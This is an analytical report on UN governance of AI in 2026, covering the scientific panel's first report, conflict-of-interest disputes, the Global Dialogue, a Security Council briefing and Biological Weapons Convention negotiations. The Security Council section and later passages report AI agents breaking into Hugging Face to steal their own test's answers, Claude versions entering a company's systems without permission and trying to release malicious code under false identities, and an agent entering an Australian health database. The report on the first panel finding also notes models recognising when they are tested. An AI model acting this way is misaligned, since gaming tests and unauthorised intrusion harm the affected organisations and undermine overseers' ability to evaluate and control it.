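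The United States objected to the UN's role. According to the UN record of the meeting, the US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also warned against attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so this warning applies more to what might follow from its findings than to the panel itself. The record contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

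Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative argued that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the 40 names together, Ukraine could not reject one without withholding support from the other 39. Voting on each name separately would have solved that problem but created a worse one, since any state could then have campaigned against a rival's scientists.

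Britain voted in favour and urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the members to write their own rules.

### How the members wrote the first report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. It published its report less than four months later. In that time, the members met in person once, for three days in Madrid, and held more than 60 meetings online.

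Bengio described the method to the Assembly on 19 June, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members chose seven themes and ranked the working groups they wanted to join. All members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer kept each group on schedule but had no extra say over content. A smaller editorial group, also open to all members, dealt with urgent decisions. The panel had not yet set up a system for consulting outside experts but might do so later.

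Ressa told the Assembly that members had found agreement across national lines "remarkably easy" on most issues, but that consensus among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre. She said governments should therefore treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The published text represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

The haste led to small errors. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but it doesn't name a country. The body gives roughly 60%, for the United States, compared with 1940. The bibliography also lists one major source twice under different numbers. These errors don't affect any main finding, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them, and a government that wanted to dismiss the report could use them.

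### What the report found

The members' central warning is that safeguards are lagging. They also cite a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. Testers are struggling to keep pace, partly because models can memorise published answers and increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Developers also design most of the safety tests for their own models, so assurance depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

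A second group of findings is about who controls the technology. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. Meanwhile, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and even among advanced economies, most lack the technical staff to assess the most capable models.

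The panel is more positive about narrow systems with a defined purpose. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat those who tested positive. A trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye compared an ordinary chatbot with a version that gave guided hints. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice but underperformed when tested later. The guided version raised practice results by 127% and reduced the later harm.

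Policymakers face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They can act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late. The panel found more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from laws to company pledges, but little measurement of whether any of them work.

The panel also acknowledges that it can't say whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy. Employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about AI's energy and water use, its supply chain, or its long-term effects on individuals and societies.

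Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the report plays down disagreement, although documenting disagreement is part of the panel's task. This criticism seems partly right. The report presents conflicting studies, for example on employment, but a reader can't tell where the panel's 40 members disagreed or how strongly.

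The same critics object that the panel warns about developers testing their own models but then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The objection is strongest for cyberattacks, where the main example draws heavily on accounts by Anthropic, which built the model, and Mozilla, which used it to find flaws in the Firefox browser. It is weaker for the estimate that task lengths are doubling, which comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. For some capabilities, the developer's evidence may be all there is, but the panel could at least label it as such.

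### Biological misuse and the work left for 2027

The report says little about biological misuse. Its main statement is one bullet point in the list of evidence gaps, where the members write that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents. They add that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic, "remain poorly understood". The passage cites none of the studies. Elsewhere, the members name biotechnology among the fields in which novices might misuse advanced AI, and mention that recent evaluation standards consider whether AI could help private actors spread biological threats.

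One benefit of AI in biology is AlphaFold, a system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Over 3 million researchers use the results.

A biosecurity official can therefore cite the report as evidence that the risk is growing, but not for any particular estimate of its size. The report does not discuss DNA suppliers or laboratory controls. A fuller assessment would fit well in the brief on malicious use by non-state actors that the EU requested in June. However, the panel's July list of topics for future briefs includes the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not biology. The list is open, so the panel could still add it.

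The first full annual report is due in 2027 and, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, will inform the second Global Dialogue that May. The panel has promised to consult more widely with scientists outside its ranks before then. It still has to explain to governments how it selects topics, weighs evidence and settles disputes. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference after only one full report, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that opens in September 2027.

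### Two other ways to control the wording

The UN panel most closely resembles the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Bengio chairs it too. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write it have full discretion over its content. The second edition came out in February 2026.

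The older model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). All its member governments meet in a plenary that sets the rules, including those for conflicts of interest and report approval. Governments help define the questions and review drafts. Scientists write the long chapters and remain responsible for the evidence in them. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus.

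| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who decides the wording | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | The 40 members, by broad consensus | One year, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | A chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The writers | About one year |
| IPCC | Governments nominate; an elected bureau selects | Scientists for the chapters, governments for the summary | Six to seven years |

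Line-by-line approval gives a summary political weight. A government that has accepted every sentence can't easily claim later that it never agreed with the science, which helps explain why the International Court of Justice could rely on the IPCC in its climate opinion. But approval takes time, and one objecting delegation can weaken a sentence that the evidence supports. Tucker and colleagues call this stage the IPCC's most serious independence problem. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

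For AI, the delay alone would probably rule the method out. If the task lengths in the panel's report kept doubling every seven months, the slower of its two rates, they would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. Depending on the rate, they would grow between threefold and eightfold in a single year, so an annual report partly describes systems that people have already stopped using.

The International AI Safety Report lacks most of that political weight because no government has to answer for its text, but it can be produced faster and can include findings that a government dislikes. It focuses on risks from general-purpose AI, which leaves out much of what developing countries ask about, such as access to computing power and the cost of catching up.

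The UN panel lies between the two. States chose its members but can't edit its text, which in theory is a good arrangement for both sides. States kept more influence than this suggests, because they can still shape the panel through its funding, the choice of its next members and the decision on its future. The 40 members must also agree on the text, which already softens it somewhat, as government editing would.

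The two AI reports are also less independent of each other than their separate origins suggest. Bengio was involved in both, and the UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* repeatedly, including for the "evidence dilemma". Agreement between them is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Governments had raised conflicts of interest before the first report appeared. At the June briefing, the EU asked what the panel did about them in practice, "given that many members have affiliations" with technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa had already told the Assembly that members felt the pull of governments and of a field that industry largely funds, but had "held the line".

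A week after publication, Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel had named its donors without giving amounts, conditions or the split between money and services, and had published no declarations of interest by individual members. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture". One cause of these gaps is resolution 79/325, which requires donations to be public and members to disclose their interests, but does not state that anyone outside the UN should see those disclosures.

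The sharpest allegation came on 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" in response. The rules require members to disclose conflicts but do not bar people who have them, so the UN could acknowledge conflicts without admitting that they had affected any finding.

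The panel says publicly that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep its advice impartial. This tells critics that members have declared their interests to the UN, but not who reads the declarations or whether members ever have to recuse themselves.

In *One Expert, Many Seats*, the commentator Kahl (2026) complains that each of Bengio's roles may be properly governed, but nobody is shown to check how they fit together. He doesn't claim that Bengio broke a rule. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero and founder of Mila, a Quebec AI institute. Kahl reports that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition, and gave as its first reason Bengio's position as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. Kahl also writes that Bengio sits on the advisory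 board of a programme that funds a project he leads.

The names of the four donors, the affiliations that members list, and the British contract notice are on record. The claim that these ties changed what the panel wrote is an inference, and the published text gives it mixed support. If money from people who invested in AI companies had made the members lenient, they would probably not have written that safety depends on developers' goodwill, or concluded from the OpenAI incident that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

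A different kind of bias would fit the text better. Tucker and colleagues observe that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members, though they say they do not doubt those members' integrity. In the UN press release for the report, Bengio stressed deceptive AI behaviour and the possibility of catastrophic harm. But experts usually study what they think is important, so a panel's priorities would overlap with its members' research with or without bias. Only a record of how the panel chose its topics could show whether bias explains the overlap.

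Excluding everyone with ties to industry would probably be a bad remedy for conflicts of interest, though the simplest, because much of the private sector's knowledge of AI exists only inside companies. The United Nations University (2025) advises scientific panels to draw on private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. Other bodies rely on disclosure, with varying strictness. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms.

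Tucker and colleagues favour the public version, together with a standing committee and rules on when members must stand aside. Disclosure takes little space. Their own article ends with two short notes, one on Dignum's service on the advisory body that proposed the panel and the other on grants the outlet has received from the Omidyar Network. The panel's members have already had to submit declarations to the UN, so publishing them would mainly require the members' consent. Rules on standing aside would take longer to write, and they would matter most for briefs like the one in September, when the panel judges an incident at a single named company and a member may work for a competitor.

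## Turning advice on AI into United Nations decisions

The scientific panel was the first of seven recommendations from an earlier group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Guterres convened that body in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. Three days later the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which states promised to set up a panel and a dialogue on AI.

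Three days is too short for a report to change a text that diplomats had negotiated for months, so any influence must have come earlier, through the interim report and the people involved. The UN technology envoy's office served as the body's secretariat and also helped prepare the Compact, so its staff could carry ideas between the two. When a recommendation matches a clause in the Compact, it is therefore hard to tell which came first.

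### What happened to the seven recommendations

Besides AI, the Compact covers internet access, the digital economy, online safety and data. States adopted it by consensus. Eleven months later, resolution 79/325 turned its two main promises on AI into working institutions.

| Recommendation | What states agreed in the Compact | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks | To establish a panel with balanced geographic representation | 40 members, one report a year, briefs when the panel sees a need | Adopted, with a lighter schedule |
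| A policy dialogue twice a year, where states could also share serious AI incidents | To start a dialogue alongside existing UN meetings | Two days a year, with no set role for incidents | Weakened |
| An AI standards exchange with a register of definitions and tests | To call on standards bodies to cooperate | Left to existing bodies such as ITU | Weakened |
| A network to build countries' capacity | To support partnerships and training | 27 centres of excellence | Adopted |
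| A global fund for AI | To ask the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | A proposal for $3 billion | Postponed |
| A global framework for AI data | To ask for a working group on data governance in general | One of several overlapping efforts | Weakened |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | To ask for a proposal for an office on digital matters | ODET, with six core posts at the start | Adopted, with a broader subject |

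Recommendations that needed little more than meeting rooms and volunteers survived best, while those that required money or would have led governments to disclose something were weakened most. The advisory body wanted states to create a fund, but in the Compact, states only asked for financing options that took this recommendation into account. This let them postpone the decision without rejecting the idea.

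The change to the dialogue is less visible but may matter more. The advisory body had listed the voluntary sharing of AI incidents that stretched or exceeded what state agencies could handle as one of the dialogue's purposes. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned, and hold open discussions. A government could still present an incident as a lesson learned, but it is not expected to.

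Some of the weakening was probably sensible. A second dialogue each year would have burdened small delegations, and quarterly digests would have been hard for a panel that met in person only once before its first report. The advisory body also showed some restraint. It considered an international AI agency with monitoring and verification powers but decided not to recommend one for the time being.

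### How the Global Dialogue works

Two ambassadors to the UN, one from a developed and one from a developing country, run each Dialogue. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador ran the Geneva meeting of 6–7 July 2026. They consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society for months beforehand, collected written submissions, and grouped the subjects of resolution 79/325 into themes. One covered AI's opportunities and its social, economic and cultural effects. Another covered gaps in capacity, including in access to computing power and open-source models, and a third covered safe and trustworthy AI.

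The UN billed Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, and Luc Frieden, Luxembourg's prime minister, as featured guests alongside Guterres. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, and Schoemaker recounts that its representative predicted the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology". That is a bigger demand than access to the technology itself, because a country can buy computing power without gaining a say over the standards that come with it.

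The meeting's output was a summary that the co-chairs published in September. It has no legal force, and it has little political force because the co-chairs wrote it on their own authority and no government has to defend its wording. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the summary's most useful point, which is that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". States had not agreed what to govern, what to do first or which bodies should do it. Even choosing the themes had taken careful diplomacy to keep the support of every member state.

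The New York meeting on 3–4 May 2027 has a harder task. According to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), the Assembly's president appointed Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs on 16 October. They must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the Compact's review in September 2027.

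An agreed text would carry more weight than a summary because states would have to agree to it, but that would also let a determined minority block it or reduce it to generalities. The divided committee vote on AI in November 2026 is a bad sign, since fewer than half of the states that took part supported the draft. The co-chairs will probably make more progress with a few definitions than with a list of principles. For example, states would need a shared definition of an AI incident before they could compare reports, and the definition would not oblige anyone to report incidents.

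If the panel's first full report comes out in the spring, governments will have settled most of their positions before they read it. An adviser who wants the science to shape the text would do better to use the panel's existing report and briefs in the winter consultations.

### What the Compact's 2027 review can change

The review is the natural time for the Assembly to extend, change or end the panel and the Dialogue. States could also return to the ideas they weakened in 2024, such as the fund, or give the Dialogue a regular session on incidents. They can't use the review to impose duties on states or companies, or to change the rules of groups outside the UN.

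There are now many of those groups. Schoemaker lists the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states led by China founded in Shanghai in July 2026, and Pax Silica, a US-led effort to coordinate the materials and resources for AI computing. He also lists the OECD's principles, the G7's code, a network of AI safety institutes and arrangements among Southeast Asian states. Each decides its own membership. He writes that countries with little to offer are left waiting in line, and that these groups don't work as governance mechanisms for them.

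His most practical proposal is peer review, in which governments examine one another's policies and publish the results. He cites the UN's reviews of human rights records and the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of its members' economies as cases where this changed conduct without binding authority. The IMF example is weaker than it looks, because members have a treaty obligation to hold the consultations and supply data, and many may one day need a loan. A review of AI policy would start without either advantage. It might still work among governments that want to show investors or voters that their rules are sound, and it would cost much less than the fund.

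Schoemaker also advises against creating a new institution to connect the existing groups, and says nobody is asking for one. He would rather have the UN help separately built arrangements work together. The United States might tolerate this more easily than a new body. But he also wants a common set of expectations for every arrangement, which Washington could see as global governance under another name.

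### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

Unlike the panel and the Dialogue, the Security Council can take up military AI and make decisions that bind states, but it has no regular process for AI. The country that holds its monthly presidency decides whether the Council discusses the subject. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that Britain held the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024. South Korea followed in September 2025.

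Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explains in the essay *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) that France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 because of events that summer. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own test. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, also entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the OpenAI agents over five days, and that the September meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI.

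Barrot also had to explain why this concerned the Council, which deals with threats to international peace. According to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain. This is a better legal basis than the July break-in, which had no hostile state or group behind it. Liberia, an elected member, took a broader view. Its ambassador argued that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and stability falls within the Council's responsibilities, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

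Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, spoke first and asked for the most. In his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he proposed that governments license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy, report all security incidents, and carry liability insurance. He also asked for a common definition of incidents, a shared reporting mechanism, and international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design. He rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down.

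These are policy demands, and the panel's mandate is to be non-prescriptive. Bengio is free to speak for himself, and he published the speech on his personal website. But the news reports introduced him as the panel's co-chair, and a government that distrusts the panel is unlikely to separate the two roles. His title probably brought the speech more attention but also did some damage to the panel's reputation for neutrality. Saying at the start that he spoke in a personal capacity would have reduced that damage.

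Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, asked for common standards to measure what frontier models can do and how risky they are. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share information about new threats. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

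Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made three requests:

- Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
- Ways for states to assess what frontier models can do and to verify that others keep their commitments.
- Common standards for testing models, with a system to notify other countries of incidents that matter for global security.

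Amodei put the narrow agreements first because they are easiest to reach (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council*). A ban on AI-made biological weapons should be easy to support, since the Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540 already cover such weapons. A new ban could also cover conduct that the older texts don't clearly address, such as releasing a model that gives detailed help with a pathogen to anyone who asks, and it could commit the few states outside the Convention. If it only repeated the existing prohibition, it would add very little without the verification in Amodei's second request, which is much harder to agree on.

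Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, wanted to require developers to share complete records of what their AI agents did. He differed from the others on the remedy, favouring open-source tools and warning against policy driven by fear, because he saw the greatest danger in a few companies and countries having powerful AI that others lacked.

All four speakers asked for some form of incident reporting or disclosure, and three asked for common tests or definitions. The advisory body had recommended versions of both in 2024, and states had weakened both. This suggests that states gave up the parts they would soon need most. The speakers didn't necessarily take the ideas from the advisory body's report, since anyone who studies aviation safety would arrive at something similar.

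### How the governments answered

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in the Council or anywhere else. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports his argument that worries about control are no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a new global structure. He also offered US allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits.

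China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned that major powers could use a lead in AI for "digital hegemony" and called the technology "a shared asset for all humanity". He wanted more cooperation on open-source models and public oversight of technology companies. China has supported the UN process fairly steadily. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), its deputy foreign minister welcomed resolution 79/325 as a significant step forward. China was also founding its own organisation in Shanghai the same month as the Geneva Dialogue, so it doesn't depend on the UN to achieve its aims.

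Britain came closest to accepting what the companies had asked for. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that the company heads were telling governments not to rely on them to prevent a disaster, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to put the control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.

Barrot compared AI to the early atomic age and called for international regulation. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026). In the same report, Russia's representative agreed that humans must keep control of AI but insisted that each state should decide on the controls for itself. Two permanent members, then, opposed binding global rules, though for very different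 reasons, and either could veto a resolution.

### What came of the meeting

Neither the Associated Press nor Xinhua reported a resolution or a statement from the Council. The format made one unlikely, because the Council holds briefings mainly to hear speakers. Five weeks later, Barrot, who had initiated the meeting, described it as the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible. He had reason to present the meeting favourably, but made only a modest claim in calling it a first stage.

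Even a presidential statement would have been difficult, because it needs the agreement of all 15 Council members. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes reportedly tense talks over a statement on terrorism that members were due to adopt on 11 September, with new language on technology among the points in dispute. The Council has agreed on terrorism since 2001 but has no such history of agreement on frontier AI.

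The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that the Security Council is poorly equipped to deal with AI. The Council has no regular access to technical experts, and its members have barely worked out when AI would count as a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, a finding that allows the Council to impose binding measures. Its methods also assume an identifiable culprit, but the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting against their developer's wishes. The permanent members don't agree enough to create a new body for AI, so the paper recommends recurring briefings and better use of the Council's existing expert groups.

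The same paper argues that the Council's debates also have a slower effect. When states repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in one forum after another, it can gradually become customary international law, which binds states because they follow a practice and believe the law requires it. This may happen, but speeches are the weakest kind of practice. A state that objects openly and consistently while a custom is forming can usually avoid being bound by it, and the United States has now objected in the Council two years in a row.

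That week produced a concrete result, but outside the Council. Before the Chinese president's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation calls the outcome a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents. The two governments had therefore taken up one of the companies' requests without the UN.

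### The case against new global structures

The US position is recent. The United States convened the Council's second meeting on AI in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that by September 2025 Kratsios was telling the Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI. His speeches leave out some of the better arguments for this view.

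One objection to having a UN body regulate AI concerns enforcement. Most of the leading companies and most of the known computing power for AI are in the United States, so US law already reaches them. A UN body would have no police or courts of its own and would rely on the US government to enforce its rules. The US government could pass those rules without the UN if it wanted them, and if it didn't, they would fail in the United States, where they mattered most.

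Decisions by consensus also take a long time to reach and to correct. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams. A rule that took two years to negotiate would describe models that companies had long since replaced. Changing it would take another negotiation, in which any state that benefited from the old wording could block the change.

Countries could also cheat. A limit on training powerful models would hold back only the countries that obeyed it, because nobody can yet reliably inspect another country's data centres. American and Chinese officials could each reasonably fear that their own country would comply while the other did not.

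Finally, delay can cause harm. Amodei himself told the Council about a molecular discovery by Anthropic's models that might one day be useful in gene therapy. If global rules held back such work by a few years, patients would suffer, and they would be much harder to identify than the victims of an accident.

### The case for them

Australia's experience is the best evidence for some common structure. On the day of the Council meeting, its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The News International reports that Australia learned of this only months afterwards. Although the US has jurisdiction over OpenAI, the news evidently didn't reach Canberra in time to be of much use. A duty to notify the affected country would have addressed this without slowing the development of any model.

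If states can't check whether others are cheating, that is as good a reason to start building the means of verification as it is to hold off on accepting limits. Building them takes years and needs more than one country to take part. Verification also matters to the race Bengio describes. A company or country that slows down alone may lose its place, but it can slow down more safely if it can see that its rivals have done the same.

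Fairness matters too, because people in the 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance use the same models and are exposed to the same accidents. Schoemaker observes that the states with the least leverage defend the universal forum most strongly. They do so partly out of self-interest, since they have a full vote there and hardly any influence elsewhere, but self-interest also partly explains why some powerful states prefer smaller groups.

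The company heads' support is weaker evidence than Miliband suggested. Their warnings are more credible because they go against the companies' interest in avoiding regulation. But large companies can also afford to meet testing standards and reporting duties more easily than new competitors can, and Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt. He replied that independent experts had confirmed the AI agents' behaviour. That supports the claim that the danger is real, but it doesn't show whether the companies' preferred remedies are the right ones.

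The US objections seem to me persuasive against a global licensing authority of the kind Bengio's speech could imply. Nobody has explained who would staff it, how it would gain access to the companies, or what it would do if a permanent member refused. The objections are much weaker against incident notification and shared tests, which restrict nothing. The US–China deal suggests that Washington accepts notification when it can choose its partner. The remaining dispute is whether countries like Australia should also be notified.

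### Choosing a forum

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | 193 states | By vote, though usually by consensus on AI until 2026 | Breadth; it can create and fund bodies | Cannot bind states |
| Security Council | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto | Can bind every UN member | Vetoes; no regular process for AI |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | A year of meetings steered by one presidency | No binding power; most states are absent |
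| US–China talks | Two states | Agreement between the two | Speed; both leading AI powers | Everyone else is outside |

The Assembly is good at drawing attention to AI. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in its general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The count shows interest, but some of those 128 speakers wanted opposite things. The Assembly is also the only one of these forums that has created lasting institutions for AI, and almost two years passed between the advisory body's first meeting and resolution 79/325.

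The G20 only partly deserves the reputation that smaller groups have for speed. It works by consensus, so any member can block a text. That includes India, Brazil and all five permanent members of the Security Council, which can also block texts in the Council. Britain's main advantage in 2027 will be its control of the G20 calendar, which will let it put AI before finance ministers, technology ministers and leaders in turn, and keep officials working on a draft between meetings. A group without the United States or China could move faster, but it would leave out most of the companies whose conduct it wanted to influence.

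An adviser can take a proposal to more than one forum. A definition of an AI incident could start in the G20, where most countries with large AI industries are present, and then go to the New York Dialogue for other countries to amend and endorse. Starting in the Dialogue would give poorer countries more say, but the United States might reject the text from the start.

The options differ for Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons. The General Assembly could declare it within months, but the declaration would have no legal effect. The Security Council could make it binding by extending resolution 1540, which passed unanimously in 2004 and already has a committee to follow its implementation. The United States and Russia, which oppose global governance of AI, would both have to accept that a narrow duty on biological weapons doesn't amount to it. The members of the Biological Weapons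 Convention, who have the most expertise on the subject, could spell out how their existing ban applies to AI, but any one of them could block the text.

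## Negotiating scientific advice for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no scientific panel like the UN's panel on AI, although the treaty is fifty years older than that panel. Its members have been negotiating one since 2023, along with a programme of cooperation in biology and a way to resume talks on verification. On 7 December 2026 they began the last week of negotiations that their mandate allows, with most of the text provisionally settled but several of the hardest disputes still open.

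### Why the treaty has neither inspectors nor a science body

The governments that wrote the Convention in the early 1970s banned a whole class of weapons but created no body to verify compliance. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, and many military planners thought such weapons unreliable. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty. Inspection would have been difficult because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment.

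The chemical weapons treaty of 1993 came with an organisation, inspectors and a scientific board. BWC members tried to catch up in 1994 by setting up an Ad Hoc Group, which went on to negotiate a legally binding protocol on compliance. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chair's composite text, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and company secrets. A number of non-aligned states had rejected the process for compiling the text, according to CBW Events, a reporting service that has covered BWC meetings since 2006.

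The talks stopped, but members never cancelled the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. When they created the present working group in 2022, they stated that it does not replace the Ad Hoc Group, so a state that would rather resume the protocol talks can still cite the older mandate.

The convention's members have an Implementation Support Unit, which opened in 2006 with three staff. A fourth post is funded only until 2027. The unit runs meetings, maintains databases and collects states' reports on their biological activities, but it has no mandate to evaluate those reports.

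Scientific advice has mostly come in papers for the review conferences, which members hold about every five years. According to SIPRI, in April 2022 the preparatory committee asked the Implementation Support Unit for a background document on new science and technology for that year's conference. The conference opened on 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next one is in 2027, so under the existing system members would first fully review what chatbots mean for biology almost five years after ChatGPT's release.

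### The bargain of 2022

The United States had ended the protocol talks, but according to CBW Events, a US under secretary of state, Bonnie Jenkins, proposed a working group at a meeting in 2021. The 2022 review conference agreed to form the group, assigned it seven topics and gave it fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. The table shows some of the chair's proposals on each topic in the October 2025 draft of the BWC Working Group's report.

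| Topic | Examples from the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| International cooperation and assistance | Networks of laboratories and of biosecurity teachers |
| Scientific and technological developments | Voluntary codes of conduct; scanning for technologies open to misuse |
| Confidence-building and transparency | Help for states that struggle with the annual forms; a review of the forms every five years |
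| Compliance and verification | A new working group, open to all members |
| National implementation | Updated laws on dual-use materials and research; a contact point in each country |
| Assistance after an attack | A template for requesting help; a register of mobile laboratories and response teams |
| Organisation and money | A larger support unit; a five-year budget with 5% for contingencies |

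The conference also decided to develop two permanent mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation, and asked the group to recommend how to establish them. The two are linked politically, because countries value two of the treaty's promises differently, but there is no technical need to create both at once.

Article III commits members not to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and Article X commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Countries with large biotechnology industries tend to care more about Article III and about early warning of misuse. Many developing countries joined partly for Article X, and suspect that a science body without a cooperation programme would mainly produce reasons to refuse them technology. Each side can therefore hold back the mechanism the other wants. In August 2026 delegates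 reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other.

Under the October draft, a steering group of 20 states would recommend cooperation projects, and a voluntary fund would pay for them. States receiving a project would be encouraged to contribute 10% of its cost, or 5% if they are small island states or among the poorest countries. Steering group members should stay out of discussions of their own country's proposal. But the fund's size depends on donors, so a developing country could accept the science mechanism and find two years later that the fund was nearly empty.

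### How the science mechanism would work

The October draft proposes two standing bodies. Every state party could nominate one expert to the Review Group, which would meet for four days a year. The Reporting Committee would have up to 25 members drawn from the Review Group. Candidates could come from universities, companies, research institutes, and defence and military organisations, whereas the UN's AI panel has a non-military mandate. Members would serve in their individual capacity, generally for three-year terms, renewable once.

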